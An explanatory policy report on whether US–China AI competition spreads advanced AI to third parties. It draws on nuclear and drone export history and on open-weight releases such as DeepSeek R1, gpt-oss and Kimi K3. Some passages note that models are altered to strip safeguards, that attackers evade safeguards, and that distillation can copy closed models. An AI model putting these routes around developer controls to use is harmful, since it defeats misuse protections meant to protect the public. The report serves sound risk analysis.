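# How the US–China AI Race Spreads Advanced AI to Third Parties, and How to Judge the Risk

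## What the claim says and what has to be judged

The United States and China lead the world in advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat it as a field of strategic competition. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, Kyle Chan notes that American and Chinese laboratories build most of the top models and that the two countries hold the most powerful concentrations of AI computing. The collection contains essays by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue on AI and security. Much of the rest of the world gets its AI from the two countries by downloading models for free, renting them cheaply over the internet, or buying the chips and data centres that run them.

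A common worry is that competition between the United States and China gives third parties powerful AI sooner, or with fewer protections, than they would otherwise get it, and that some of them will use it to do serious harm. A third party is any other state, or any non-state actor, from a software firm to a terrorist group. "Proliferation" means the spread to third parties of AI capability that could do serious harm. "Spread" alone covers all AI capability that reaches them, much of which is ordinary, such as translation, coding help and customer service.

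### Weights, training and compute

The models at issue are neural networks, very large webs of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a strength, stored as a number called a weight, or parameter. GLM-5, which the Chinese developer Zhipu released in February 2026, has 744 billion weights, according to *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. During training, the developer feeds the network huge amounts of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each mistake until mistakes become rarer. The trained model is a set of computer files, so anyone who has the files has the model.

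Training is the expensive part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The main training stage alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model, called inference, means using its fixed weights to compute an answer to a question, and it takes far less hardware for any one user. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that some downloadable models still need specialised machines, while others fit on a personal device. Compute means the chips and data-centre capacity used for both training and inference.

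Running a model costs far less than training it, so a group that could never afford to train a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence, released or not) may well be able to run one that somebody else has trained. The cost of reaching any fixed level of ability also falls fast. Toner's April 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, observes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

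### Closed and open models

A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights on servers it controls and sells access to the model. Customers use an app, or their software sends requests through a programming interface (API), and every request passes through those servers. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), this lets the developer monitor usage, limit its rate, detect and investigate abuse, update the safeguards, revoke a customer's access and withdraw the model. Safeguards are measures that stop or detect misuse, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring usage and banning accounts.

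Working with Microsoft, OpenAI used these controls to detect and disrupt government-linked hacking groups that were using its GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 models in cyber operations. OpenAI told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, that it could not have done this if the weights had been public, because the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of a 2024 study of open models, also concluded from this case that adversaries may use closed models even when open ones are available. Closed models have other weaknesses. Attackers still get round safeguards at a high rate, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and thieves could steal the weights, although the report's experts knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025.

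An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Most such models are not fully "open source", because the developer withholds the training data and code. The developer cannot control copies that others have downloaded. Hosting websites can remove a model, which deters casual users, but determined users can find a copy elsewhere. Anyone who already has a copy can also refuse later fixes.

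Holders can also remove the safeguards trained into the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports thousands of open text models that people have altered specifically to disable safeguards. Not every user needs the skill to do this, because one person can share an altered version with many others, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) stresses.

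How much this matters depends on what the model could already do. Removing a model's refusals does not give it knowledge of pathogens that it lacked. OpenAI reported that even versions of its open gpt-oss models altered for misuse stayed below its thresholds for high capability. Some developers filter hazardous material out of the training data, which resists later tampering much better than safeguards added at the end, though it may also remove some useful ability. It is still uncertain how well such methods withstand real attackers. The same freedom to modify models also lets a hospital keep patient data on its own machines, or a small team adapt a model to a language that no large company serves.

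### Four links between rivalry and harm

The worry about the race joins four statements, and it needs all of them to be true:

1. Rivalry changes what governments and firms decide.
2. Those decisions put capability in third parties' hands.
3. Some third parties can misuse that capability and want to.
4. Harm follows that defences do not stop.

Signs that rivalry affects decisions are easy to find. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies urged Washington not to restrict open weights, in a letter Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the push to the debut of Kimi K3, a strong Chinese open model. But much of the letter's case would stand even if China had no AI industry, because businesses would still want cheap models for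 routine work and would not want to be locked in to one supplier. If a firm would have published its weights for those reasons anyway, the race did not cause the release. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) rates it close to certain that wars between smaller powers also spread capability.

When governments act on security grounds, they may restrict access to AI. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Beijing could also restrict access. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight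 Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping called for both openness and "security and controllability" in a single July speech, and argues that China has not yet decided how to balance them.

A group that possesses an advanced model may still be unable to misuse it. The risk depends on uplift, which is how much more a person or group can achieve with the model than with their other tools. As Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a would-be bioterrorist with a compliant model still has to obtain materials, get access to specialised equipment and learn practical laboratory skills. A group that fails at any of these steps cannot carry out the attack, however capable the model is.

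Defenders can also break the chain at the last moment. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches software for unknown flaws, reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025. It is doubtful that this example carries over to other fields. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects biology to favour the attacker, because a capable enough model might help weaponise a pandemic virus quickly, while vaccines and other countermeasures take years to deploy.

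Every link has to hold for harm to occur, so their strengths multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 groups obtain a dangerous capability and 40 of them would have lacked it without the rivalry. One group in 20 has the means and motive to attack and does so once, and defences stop four attacks in five. The rivalry then accounts for 40 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.4 successful attacks, while the other 60 groups account for 0.6 that would have happened anyway. Halving any one factor halves the result, so a very large download count alone does little to establish the level of risk. If the 40 groups would have obtained the same capability a year later without the rivalry, it has added a year of exposure. The harm attributable to the rivalry is then the harm during that year that better-prepared defenders would have prevented.

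Analysts often assess an open model by its marginal risk, the increase in danger beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one. Rivalry may make this worse, because when two sets of suppliers release models in turn, each release raises the baseline and makes the next one look less dangerous.

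### Using a service, holding the weights, owning the compute

Reports that US or Chinese AI is "spreading" can refer to three things, which differ in what a third party gains and in whether anyone can take it back.

Someone who uses a service can do what the provider permits, plus whatever its safeguards fail to block. The user never has access to the model's weights, and the provider can cut off the service overnight, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June. But the provider cannot take back what the user has already obtained, such as working code or a plan. The user can also train a weaker model on saved answers. This is called distillation, and it can transfer some of a closed model's ability without anyone stealing the weights.

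A third party that holds a model's weights can run the model without permission or supervision, adapt it to its own purposes and pass it on. Nobody can reliably reverse this. The third party still needs enough compute, and the model won't improve unless the third party improves it or the developer publishes a better one. Many Chinese models are available both as free weights and through a low-priced API, as Remler describes. A company in Jakarta that pays for the API can lose access, but if it downloads the same model, it can keep it permanently.

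Chips contain no AI capability by themselves, but a third party that owns them can run any model weights it can get, for as many users or automated agents as the hardware supports, and can modify those weights. With a large enough cluster, data and engineers, it can also train its own models. An exporting government can refuse future sales, but recovering chips it has already let go is much harder. Rented capacity is different because the provider can cut off access. Toner considers chip controls useless for stopping someone who stacks eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can assemble the hundreds of thousands that frontier training may require.

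### Where opinion divides

Remler sees proliferation and foreign dependence on Chinese systems as the two main ways China's AI threatens the United States. Chan and Zheng Lefeng, writing for Brookings, fear that malicious groups will choose whichever country's models have the weakest restrictions. The industry letter, which had more than 270 signatories by early August 2026, says open weights are good for competition, customers and defenders, but concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that anyone can hold back a capability for more than a few months, and would focus on making society more resilient. Qi Haotian, also writing for Brookings, adds that broad restrictions could widen the technology gap facing poorer countries. Toner's position falls between these views. She takes the danger of catastrophic misuse seriously but rejects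 indefinite restriction, and wants to use the delay before a capability spreads to prepare for it.

The camps are closer on policy than their rhetoric suggests. Amodei, whose company sells closed models and so competes with free ones, opposes banning open models and calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disagrees with the letter's signatories, many of whom profit from open weights, mainly about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He also says the misuse risk is the same whether the weights come from China or anywhere else. This argument concerns the risk after a release and doesn't address how many releases the rivalry caused.

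Judging the claim therefore takes several steps, and the choice of comparison has to come first because every later figure depends on it:

1. Choose what to compare the present with: a world where firms compete but governments do not treat AI as a contest, or one where Washington and Beijing have agreed limits.
2. Trace how capability reaches third parties, through open-weight releases, through cheaper and smaller models, and through exports of chips, data centres and complete AI systems.
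3. Measure how far third parties are behind the frontier.
4. Separate the part of the spread that the race causes from the part that commerce, research and other conflicts would produce anyway.
5. Judge the misuse that results, by non-state actors in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons, and by smaller states.
6. Compare the measures that could slow the spread or soften its effects, counting the benefits each would sacrifice.

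## Choosing a comparison, with lessons from nuclear and drone exports

Whether the race spreads AI to third parties depends on what the race is compared with. Suppose a Chinese company publishes the weights of a strong model to win customers for its cloud business, and a university in Nairobi downloads them. If Washington and Beijing had taken no strategic interest in AI, the university would probably still have had the model, because the company would still want the customers. Compared with that world, the download probably doesn't count as spread caused by the race. It does count if the comparison is with a world where the two governments had agreed to keep models that strong off the internet, because the university would not have had the model.

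In the commercial case, firms compete freely, including across borders, but neither government treats AI as a contest with the other. Neither promotes AI exports to win allies or uses chip controls against its rival, though either may have ordinary safety laws. The difference between this case and the present is the effect of the rivalry between the two governments.

In the restraint case, Washington and Beijing have agreed to limit the development or release of the most capable models, and they keep to those limits. The gap between that world and the present is the harm caused by failing to agree. This gap will usually be larger, because it counts releases that firms would have made for money anyway as effects of the race.

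Advanced AI may spread more in the commercial case than it does now, because removing the rivalry also removes the controls that come with it. The race could therefore have reduced supply overall. AI could still spread in the restraint case, because an agreement between the US and China would not bind a laboratory in Paris or Seoul.

### How rivalry can raise or lower supply

The fullest theory of supplier competition comes from the study of nuclear exports. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that a buyer facing several sellers with no common rules can get a lower price, a better product and looser terms of use. A seller known for enforcing strict terms loses contracts to one that isn't. This happens even without an open auction, because every seller knows the buyer has other options.

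Great powers also bid for allegiance. Colgan and Miller (2019), in *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing*, name "outbidding" and "competitive shaming" among the ways one bloc's conduct changes what happens inside the other. Refusing a customer can also increase supply, because the customer can turn to a rival supplier that may have political reasons to agree.

Haste and competition also lead sellers to weaken the conditions of sale, since they lose little by doing so. Gibbons (2021) finds little evidence that Russia and China press nuclear customers to accept the strictest safeguards. Both have deals to assist with Egypt's planned reactor at El Dabaa, although Egypt refuses to accept an Additional Protocol, which would give international inspectors wider access.

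Rivalry can also restrict supply. A government that expects a technology to decide wars will keep it secret, often even from its friends, and will license or forbid exports. *Exporting the Bomb* (Kroenig 2010) argues that powerful states have a particular reason to do so, because a country's nuclear weapons constrain the states that could otherwise invade or threaten it. A superpower can threaten almost any country, so it loses from nearly every new arsenal, and it presses the states that depend on its protection not to help build one.

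Rivals may even collude to keep others out by forming a cartel, a group of suppliers that apply the same rules so that a buyer refused by one can't get a better offer from another. But Gheorghe expects cartels to fail when security rivalry is intense, because each power is tempted to undermine the other. Successful collusion is therefore better evidence about the restraint case than about an unrestrained race.

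### Nuclear technology

The United States at first kept its nuclear technology secret, and its Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted cooperation even with Britain and Canada, its wartime partners. The Soviet Union discouraged nuclear work among its satellite states. Within a decade both countries were exporting nuclear technology. President Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace in December 1953, offering nuclear assistance to countries that renounced nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union soon launched a similar programme.

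According to Gheorghe, Britain, Canada, France, Norway and Sweden could already build reactors when the superpowers entered the market, and had few qualms about selling them. Others had opened that market, and the superpowers entered it partly to control it. Much of the reactor trade would therefore have existed in a commercial case as well, so the race caused less of the spread than it appears to have.

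India is the clearest example of what the rivalry added. In July 1955 Homi Bhabha, the head of its nuclear programme, accepted an invitation to Moscow just as Washington was arranging a research reactor near Bombay. Indian officials would neither confirm nor deny a Soviet deal, and later volunteered details of what Moscow could provide. American firms later built India's first nuclear power stations and helped with its first reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. India refused to put imported facilities under international safeguards and negotiated looser bilateral terms instead. Its 1974 nuclear test used plutonium produced in a Canadian reactor and extracted with American-derived reprocessing technology.

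Yet Bhabha also played suppliers on the same side of the Cold War against each other, so the tactic did not require a superpower contest. After France offered a reactor, India told the British about it, and in 1955 Britain supplied a better design on better terms.

Soviet aid to China had a clearer strategic motive. Between 1958 and 1960, Moscow provided key parts for a uranium-enrichment plant and a plutonium-reprocessing plant, and trained Chinese technicians. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) recounts that Moscow did so partly because it feared an American attack on mainland China after a crisis over Taiwan. China tested a bomb in 1964. In the 1980s it gave Pakistan enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design, and Pakistan in turn supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Aid motivated by one rivalry thus led to a series of transfers that lasted more than forty years and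 continued long after the original motive had gone.

#### Did the aid produce bombs?

Kroenig tested this across 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. He excluded ordinary power reactors and counted only "sensitive" assistance: help with weapon design, significant quantities of weapons-grade material, or help building enrichment or reprocessing plants. His Cox hazard model estimates how much a factor multiplies the chance that a country without the bomb will acquire it at any moment. With other influences held constant, the estimated multiplier for sensitive assistance was about 8.1 (e raised to the coefficient, 2.093), an increase of roughly 711 per cent. Among the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, the increase was 338 per cent.

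These effects are large but rest on few events. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and only three (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance. The result held when Kroenig removed each of the three in turn, and when he compared recipients with similar countries that got no help. Even so, nine of his twelve recipients had no bomb by 2000.

Kroenig's list of suppliers is more useful than the coefficient for judging a race between two leaders. The Soviet Union appears once, as China's supplier, and the United States does not appear. France supplied five of the twelve recipients, and the other suppliers were China, Pakistan, Italy and Germany. Kroenig rejects the idea that such suppliers mainly wanted money. He argues that states help when they could not project military power over the recipient, when they share an enemy with it, and when they do not depend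 on a superpower for their own security. Gheorghe, by contrast, treats market share as the seller's main goal. *Inter-Continental Rebellion* (2026), a study of French, Canadian and West German exports between 1968 and 1978, focuses instead on how each supplier understood what it was permitted to sell.

If Kroenig is right, ending the Cold War early would have removed some strategic motives for supplying nuclear help, but also some of the dependence that let superpowers restrain their allies. His coding of cases is also open to argument. His list of twelve recipients omits India, although Gheorghe says American reprocessing technology played an essential part in India's nuclear test. Because so few countries have built bombs, one disputed case can affect the conclusions.

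Civilian nuclear aid is harder to judge. Matthew Fuhrmann assembled and statistically analyzed data on more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He argues that suppliers sign them to strengthen allies, to court the enemies of their enemies and, if the suppliers are democracies, to support other democracies. In related work, he found that countries with more of these agreements were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons.

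Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, used a different measure, whether a country was running or building power reactors, and reached a different result. Countries with these programmes were not significantly more likely than others to seek the bomb, and those that did seek it were not significantly more likely to succeed than other countries that sought it. He accepts that reactors add technical capacity, but argues that they also attract inspectors and spies and give a country more to lose from sanctions.

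The two findings can both be true, since an agreement may bring training or a research reactor without a power station. According to Miller, the restraints exist largely because governments feared that civilian nuclear power would spread weapons and attached conditions to it. A supplier that drops those conditions to win a contract therefore cannot assume that his reassuring result will still hold.

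#### Did the rivals stop it?

Washington and Moscow tried to create a joint nuclear monopoly through the United Nations in 1946 and failed. They later cooperated through the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which countries began signing in 1968. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) explains the treaty with a game-theoretic model, a mathematical model in which each state's best choice depends on what the others do. In the model, most states would give up the bomb if they expected their neighbours to do the same, but a few would have to be coerced. The superpowers can do this only if there are few holdouts and neither superpower protects one from the other. Coe and Vaynman tested the model on data about how the superpowers reacted to states that failed to join or comply, and concluded that the regime had substantially reduced proliferation.

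They argue that collusion began only in the 1960s because each superpower had previously seen advantages in letting certain clients have the bomb. Both changed their minds after some allies became harder to manage once armed. The historian Leopoldo Nuti is unconvinced. In a review published in Maddux and Macdonald (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, he gives more weight to the Soviet Union's catching up with American nuclear strength and to its fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany. Moscow kept quiet when India tested its device in 1974. By then West Germany had joined the treaty, and a nuclear India might help balance China. Miller (2015) offers a third explanation, which is that after China's 1964 test, American officials feared that one new arsenal would prompt the next. In a later exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, Coe objected that Miller neglects the Soviet role.

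On any of these accounts, the two sides could cooperate while still rivals, but they first had to conclude that further spread would hurt them more than it helped.

Gheorghe offers the broadest test of whether the cartel worked. She traced the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell sharply after 1975, when the superpowers helped create the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict such exports and must all agree to any exception. She counts seven new nuclear powers from 1945 to 1974, two from 1975 to 1990 and one from 1991 to 2014.

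The drop is less striking for third parties, because the first seven include the United States and the Soviet Union. Without those two, the rate goes from one new nuclear power every six years to one every eight, then to one in twenty-four, so the large fall comes only after the Cold War. That fits the argument in *A subtle call to greatness*, by Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, that competition between the superpowers had given holdouts room to evade pressure. It also leaves uncertain how much the suppliers' cartel contributed. Gheorghe, however, points to the twelve countries that had or wanted at least the option of a bomb between 1975 and 1980, and thinks many would have got further without the cartel.

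The Cold War looks harmful compared with a restraint case in which the 1946 attempt succeeded, because an effective suppliers' group did not arrive until 29 years later. Whether it was harmful compared with a commercial case is much less clear. France and others were willing to sell, and without the Cold War nobody would have had quite the same means of stopping them.

### Armed drones

Drones are a closer match in one respect, because the key suppliers are the United States and China. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal arrangement that the Group of Seven industrial powers set up in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles able to carry nuclear weapons. Its strictest category covers missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, and members have a strong presumption against exporting them. The Reaper, a large American drone, falls into this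 category, and for years the United States let only a few close allies have armed versions.

China is not a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime. Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) all sought armed American drones, failed to get them and bought Chinese ones. In July 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would stop applying the regime's presumption of denial to exports of large drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour. It complained that the old standard gave an unfair advantage to countries outside the regime. That November it notified Congress of a planned sale of armed Reaper-type drones to the UAE.

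US–China rivalry explains less of the spread of drones than the sequence of events suggests. The United States refused sales, Chinese manufacturers sold instead, and the United States then relaxed its rules to win the customers back. But the American refusals came from a missile-control rule older than the contest with China. Chinese manufacturers had ordinary commercial reasons to sell, and would probably have made many of the same sales without the rivalry. The clearest effect of rivalry is the American loosening in 2020, although US manufacturers had also been lobbying for it on commercial grounds.

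Restraining drone exports would have taken more than Chinese membership in the regime. Many of the drones that China sold carry less than 500 kilograms, which puts them outside the strictest category. Turkey's Bayraktar TB2 also falls outside it, and Turkey has sold that drone widely while being a member of the regime. Turkey developed its own armed drones after failing to get them from the United States. US refusals to sell had thus created a new supplier, as well as a new customer for an existing one.

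This evidence is weaker than the nuclear evidence, because the fact that countries bought Chinese drones after the US refused to sell them its own doesn't show how many would have chosen a cheaper Chinese drone even if the US had offered one. The Chinese drones also weren't always as good as the American ones. Jordan put its Chinese drones up for sale in 2019, only a few years after buying them.

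### What carries over to AI

The most transferable lesson concerns refusals. Holding back a technology protects against its spread only to the extent that other capable suppliers also hold back, and those suppliers need not be the main rival. France in the nuclear market and Turkey in the drone market would both have been easy to miss in a study of two great powers. For AI, this means looking at what developers outside the United States and China could release, and at what American and Chinese firms would release for profit, before assigning any share of the spread to the race. (The section on separating the race from other causes attempts this with numbers.)

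Kroenig's distinction between sensitive and ordinary assistance also seems worth keeping. It matches the one between proliferation and spread, which a single total of "AI exports" would hide. Conditions of sale matter too, at least where the customer still depends on the supplier. Like Miller's countries with power reactors, a government that imports a data centre has something to lose by breaking the terms. It may need more chips, repairs and software updates, while someone who has downloaded a model's weights has nothing comparable to lose.

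The nuclear analogy fails when it comes to copying. An enrichment plant takes years to build and is hard to run without experienced engineers, which is why Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until the plant there worked. Copying model weights costs almost nothing, and every recipient gets an identical copy. Nuclear technology took decades to spread from Moscow to Beijing to Islamabad and onward, but model weights can pass along a chain of downloads in an afternoon. A suppliers' group could survive an occasional bad sale because each sale supplied only one customer, whereas a single public release of weights supplies anyone who downloads them.

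A nuclear bomb also needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and inspectors can measure and track both. A country with the design and the engineers still can't build one without a few kilograms of either. Once a model's weights are public, the only comparable input is the hardware to run it, which is often ordinary. Gheorghe could also treat each country as a single supplier, because firms needed government approval to export nuclear technology. AI developers have generally been able to publish weights without approval, so an international agreement would first have to give governments control over a decision they have mostly left to companies.

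Advanced chips are the part of AI that most resembles nuclear technology. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes most of the leading AI chips, and it relies on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. A few governments can therefore restrict supply together, as the nuclear suppliers did with enrichment plants. But chip controls mainly limit training, so any AI cartel, including one that might come out of US–China talks, would have far more control over who can build new models than over who can use existing ones.

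## Tracing open-weight releases

Whether an open-weight release counts as an effect of the race depends on why the developer published the weights. If it published because officials wanted it to, or because American chip controls left it with too little hardware to serve customers itself, the rivalry between the governments is at least part of the cause. If it only wanted customers, it would have published in the commercial case too. The developer's motives matter less in a comparison with the restraint case.

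### Five motives and the evidence for each

| Motive | Evidence that would support it | Would it exist in the commercial case? |
|---|---|---|
| State influence | Officials request, fund or approve the release beforehand; state support favours open models over closed ones | Mostly not |
| Catching up with little compute | Developers short of chips publish while well-supplied ones don't; they stop publishing once they get more chips | Partly, since late starters would still have less hardware, but no export controls aimed at them |
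| Winning developers | Permissive licences, models in many sizes, and a paid product that the free model leads to | Yes |
| Undercutting a rival's prices | Prices below the cost of running the model; a licence that lets anyone resell it | Yes, unless the state covers the losses |
| Distrust of Chinese-hosted services | Foreign customers avoid the developer's own service but run the same model on servers elsewhere | Partly, since privacy worries would remain |

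Public statements are poor evidence of motive, because praise for openness is consistent with all five. What a company does when two motives conflict is better evidence. A company that only wanted to extend its country's influence would publish its best model on the freest terms, while one that wanted revenue would hold something back to sell. Timing also helps, since state support that arrives after a success can't have caused it.

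A shortage of computing power probably gives governments and companies different reasons to favor open models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes how Chinese laboratories refine each other's published models instead of training from scratch. That explains why a government short of chips would want an open industry, but not why any one company would publish, because a company could keep its own weights private and still learn from everyone else's. The advantage for a single company is more likely that other firms can run its model on their own servers.

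### China's policy record

China's government has favoured open technology for years. Its 2017 national AI plan promoted open-source platforms. The 2021 five-year plan and the "AI+" initiative of August 2025 continued the policy. Local governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have put millions into open-source AI. In its diplomacy, China contrasts this openness with American export controls and closed models.

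Luong presents the result as a national strategy, and notes that the number of Chinese open models rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI. The American total rose from 213 to 622. These figures are weak evidence that the policy caused the increase, since the policy dates from 2017 but the surge came after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Many of the subsidies Luong lists would help a closed model as much as an open one. For example, three inland regions have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half, and the state pays part of customers' costs for using models. Luong calls it an open question whether China prefers this approach or has adapted to necessity.

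*Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), concludes that state support contributed substantially to the open models' success but was not the only cause. It finds that the government seldom subsidised open developers directly and mostly helped by training engineers, funding public research and supporting the construction of computing infrastructure. China would probably have done much of this even without a race with the United States. Two measures do favour openness itself, though neither requires a company to publish its best model. Some local governments fund organisations that work with open-source communities, and a national policy document encourages academic institutions to give researchers credit for open-source contributions.

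### DeepSeek R1

The release that did most to change the industry came from DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up that grew out of High-Flyer, the hedge fund that still finances it. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that DeepSeek succeeded with limited direct state support, if any. It released its V3 model on 26 December 2024, and Premier Li Qiang invited the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a high-level symposium only after V3 had attracted wide attention.

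On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. V3's licence had limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use, but R1 came under the MIT licence, which permits almost anything. DeepSeek also published smaller models that imitated R1's reasoning, which it had built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, then suffered the largest one-day loss of value of any company in US stock-market history, largely because R1 seemed to need so little hardware. (The next section explains how DeepSeek cut its costs.)

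Other Chinese companies followed. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, but in 2025 the company published more than 100 models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, after publishing none there in 2024. ByteDance and Tencent each increased their releases eight- or ninefold, according to Hugging Face's spring report on open-source AI (2026). Meinhardt and colleagues attribute the industry's turn partly to competitive pressure from successful open models. That pressure came from other companies, so it would also have existed in the commercial case.

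The rivalry between the governments probably had a more indirect effect, through chips. American export controls, which began in October 2022, encouraged Chinese developers to design models that need little hardware. Such models are more useful to anyone who downloads them. The shortage of chips may also help explain why companies publish their models' weights. DeepSeek and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) have no large cloud business, and appear to rely on other companies' computers to run their models for clients.

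Alibaba is China's largest cloud provider, and its behaviour fits the aim of winning developers. It publishes Qwen models in many sizes and sells cloud services to the businesses that adopt them. Its open Qwen3 models include a 480-billion-parameter programming model, while its trillion-parameter Qwen3-Max has remained closed. Meinhardt and colleagues add that researchers want credibility with their peers abroad, a motive that has little to do with governments or sales.

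### Xi's endorsement

Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 with the speech *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). He urged his audience to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", then called for laws, monitoring and emergency-response systems to prevent malicious use and keep AI under human control. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, cooperation centres with six regional groupings, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries, but he did not promise that China would publish any particular model.

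The speech is good evidence that China's leaders see openness as a source of influence, but weak evidence that they cause particular releases. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of expert comments, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains why the endorsement mattered. Observers had begun to doubt that Chinese companies could continue publishing their models, because training was becoming more expensive and the models more dangerous. She thinks Beijing still sees a rare opportunity to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, though she also expects stricter rules on what companies may release. (A later section covers Beijing's discussions about limiting releases.)

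Her argument suggests a test. If Chinese companies keep publishing their best models after this stops making commercial sense, state influence becomes the most likely explanation. If they start keeping them closed as costs rise, the earlier releases probably had commercial motives.

### The American case

Western companies were giving away model weights well before China took the lead. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that the French company Mistral dominated downloads of open language models after ChatGPT appeared, then Meta with Llama 3, and then Chinese developers. Many Chinese labs initially built on Llama. Some open releases would therefore have happened without a contest between governments.

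The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", made the official American case for open models. Its domestic argument is that open models free start-ups from depending on a closed provider, let organisations keep sensitive data on their own machines, and let researchers study the weights. The plan also argues that open models could become global standards in business and research and therefore have geostrategic value. It leaves the decision to publish with developers but calls for the government to create a supportive environment for open models. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, a 2026 paper by Owen Daniels and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes this as a shift away from closed models and towards using open ones for influence, as China does.

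On 5 August 2025, less than two weeks after the plan appeared, OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. The plan can't have prompted the project, because the programmer and blogger Simon Willison was already discussing the models' delay on 30 July. Willison (2025) wondered whether OpenAI was waiting until it could clearly beat the strong Chinese models released that month. He was guessing as an outsider, but competition with Chinese companies is a more plausible influence than a week-old government document. OpenAI would have faced the same competition in the commercial case, provided DeepSeek and the others had still published their models.

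The release of gpt-oss added to the spread of advanced AI, whatever prompted it. By 23 May 2026, users had downloaded the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, 37.8 million times, about six times as often as the next most popular model in its size class.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up with funding from Alibaba and Tencent, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. At first customers could use it only through Moonshot's own apps and API, but the company promised to publish the weights by 27 July, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows AI hardware. It published them on the 27th. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files take up 1.56 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Anyone may download it, but few people own equipment that can run it.

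K3's licence was stricter than K2's, which only required the largest commercial users to display the model's name. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) quotes the new condition, which applies to companies that sell access to models and have revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, of more than $20 million over any twelve months. These companies must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before they use K3 commercially. The condition protects Moonshot from large competitors reselling its model without paying, but it does nothing to stop misuse, because a criminal group can ignore a licence.

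Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many models, was already offering K3 from seven providers on the day the weights came out, most of them at Moonshot's price.

These prices give little support to the idea that Moonshot was trying to undercut American companies. Luong compares models by a blended price, weighted three parts input to one part output, which is $6 for K3. In January 2026 the blended price was $1.20 for Moonshot's K2.5 and $4.81 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, two models with equal scores on a combined benchmark index. K3 was five times as expensive as K2.5, and cost more than a leading American model had six months earlier. But it was also more capable than K2.5, and may still have been cheaper than its closest American equivalents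 in July.

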